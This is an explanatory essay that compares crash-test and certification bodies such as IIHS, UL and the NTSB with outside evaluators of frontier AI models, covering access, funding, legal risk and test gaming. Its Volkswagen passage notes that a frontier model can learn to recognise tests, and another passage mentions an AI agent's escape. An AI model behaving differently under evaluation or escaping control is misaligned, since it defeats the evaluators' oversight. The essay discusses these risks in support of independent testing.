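Anyone can look up which products UL has certified, but UL doesn't normally announce which ones failed. A manufacturer whose product fails can fix the fault and try again, or try another laboratory. Developers' system cards leave a similar gap in what the public learns.

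### A tester that buys the product

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) is a nonprofit that car insurers founded in 1959 and still fund. It usually buys cars from dealers, crashes them and publishes a rating for each model. The manufacturer doesn't have to agree to the test and has no right to approve the result.

These ratings can be unwelcome to manufacturers. In 2012 the institute introduced a test that simulates the front corner of a car hitting a tree or pole. Of the first 11 cars it tested, all relatively expensive, only three got one of the top two ratings. Manufacturers then strengthened their cars, which suggests that publication alone can change a product when buyers care about the results.

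Some carmakers strengthened mainly the driver's side, which was the side the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tested. In 2016 the institute took seven small SUVs with good ratings for protecting the driver and crashed them on the passenger's side. Only one did well enough for a good rating. AI evaluators keep some of their questions private so that developers cannot prepare their models only for the questions on the test.

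The institute's freedom comes mainly from being able to buy the product. A departmental unit can do that too. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, part of the US Department of Transportation, also obtains cars on the market for its own crash ratings. But a minister, who has no authority over the institute's ratings, could in principle delay an agency's.

Being a nonprofit doesn't make the institute neutral, because insurers fund it. They save money when fewer people are hurt, which fits the public interest well, but they also care about repair bills. This funding does let the institute criticise a manufacturer without losing a customer. METR refuses developers' money for a similar reason, although it still needs developers to give it access to their models.

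The institute has few secrets to keep because it learns most of what it knows from the car itself. It could still be sued over a mistaken rating, though American free-speech law makes such suits difficult. In *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled against a loudspeaker maker that had sued over an inaccurate statement in a magazine review, because the maker had not shown that the magazine knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. That protection covers any private publisher, whether a company or a nonprofit.

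### Why a frontier model is not a car

The institute does not need manufacturers' permission because the cars it tests are already on sale. An evaluator cannot buy an unreleased model, and if it waits for the model to go on sale, it misses the chance to affect the release. Waiting matters less for cars because a manufacturer typically sells the same design for several years and most buyers purchase it after the crash test, whereas a frontier model may have a successor within months.

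Customers of a closed model only rent it, even after release. A car dealer can't stop the institute from crashing a car it has bought, but a developer can close the account of a tester who tries to get past the model's safeguards. The developer can also change the model between tests, and testers can't turn off the safeguards to examine the model underneath.

The closest match to the institute's work is testing models with published weights, as CAISI did in its assessment of GLM-5.2. An evaluator of any legal form, including a private one, could do the same. But this method covers only developers that publish their weights, and the strongest models are closed.

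A legislature could give recognised evaluators some of the access that car testers get by buying cars on the open market. It could require developers to sell them a version of each model with reduced safeguards, on the day of release and at the normal price. This would help outside researchers a great deal, but access before release would still require the developer's consent or a power like the AI Office's.

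The NTSB comparison fits accident investigations better than routine testing. The board starts after a crash, when there is wreckage to examine and the public wants an explanation. An evaluator testing a model before release usually has no accident to point to and must look for dangers that may not exist. NTSB investigations also often take a year or more. A report that late on an AI agent's escape could still help developers build better test environments, but the model itself would probably be out of date.

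UL and NPL can rely on agreed standards. Engineers know roughly how much current from a faulty kettle would kill a person. Nobody has an equally good measure of how much help with biology makes a model too dangerous to release, which is partly why AISI has refused to certify models. A recognised mark would give evaluators some of UL's market power, but at present it would imply more assurance than the tests can support.

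Most products can't recognise a test, but some Volkswagen diesel cars could. In 2015 US regulators announced that the company had installed software that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. University researchers working for a nonprofit had found the first signs by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software deliberately, whereas a frontier model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Evaluators also can't observe an unreleased model in ordinary use, as the researchers did with the cars.

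UL also depends little on any one manufacturer, because thousands of them pay it. Two or three developers can cut an AI evaluator off from most of the closed frontier models, so it has more reason than UL to accept a short deadline or a restrictive contract.

Aviation also has international rules for investigations, which AI lacks. Under UN aviation rules, the country where an airliner crashes normally leads the investigation, and the country that designed the aircraft can send its own investigators. When a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in 2019, Ethiopian investigators had an established way to get technical help from the United States, and the NTSB took part. AISI had no such rules when the White House asked American developers to withhold their new models from it.
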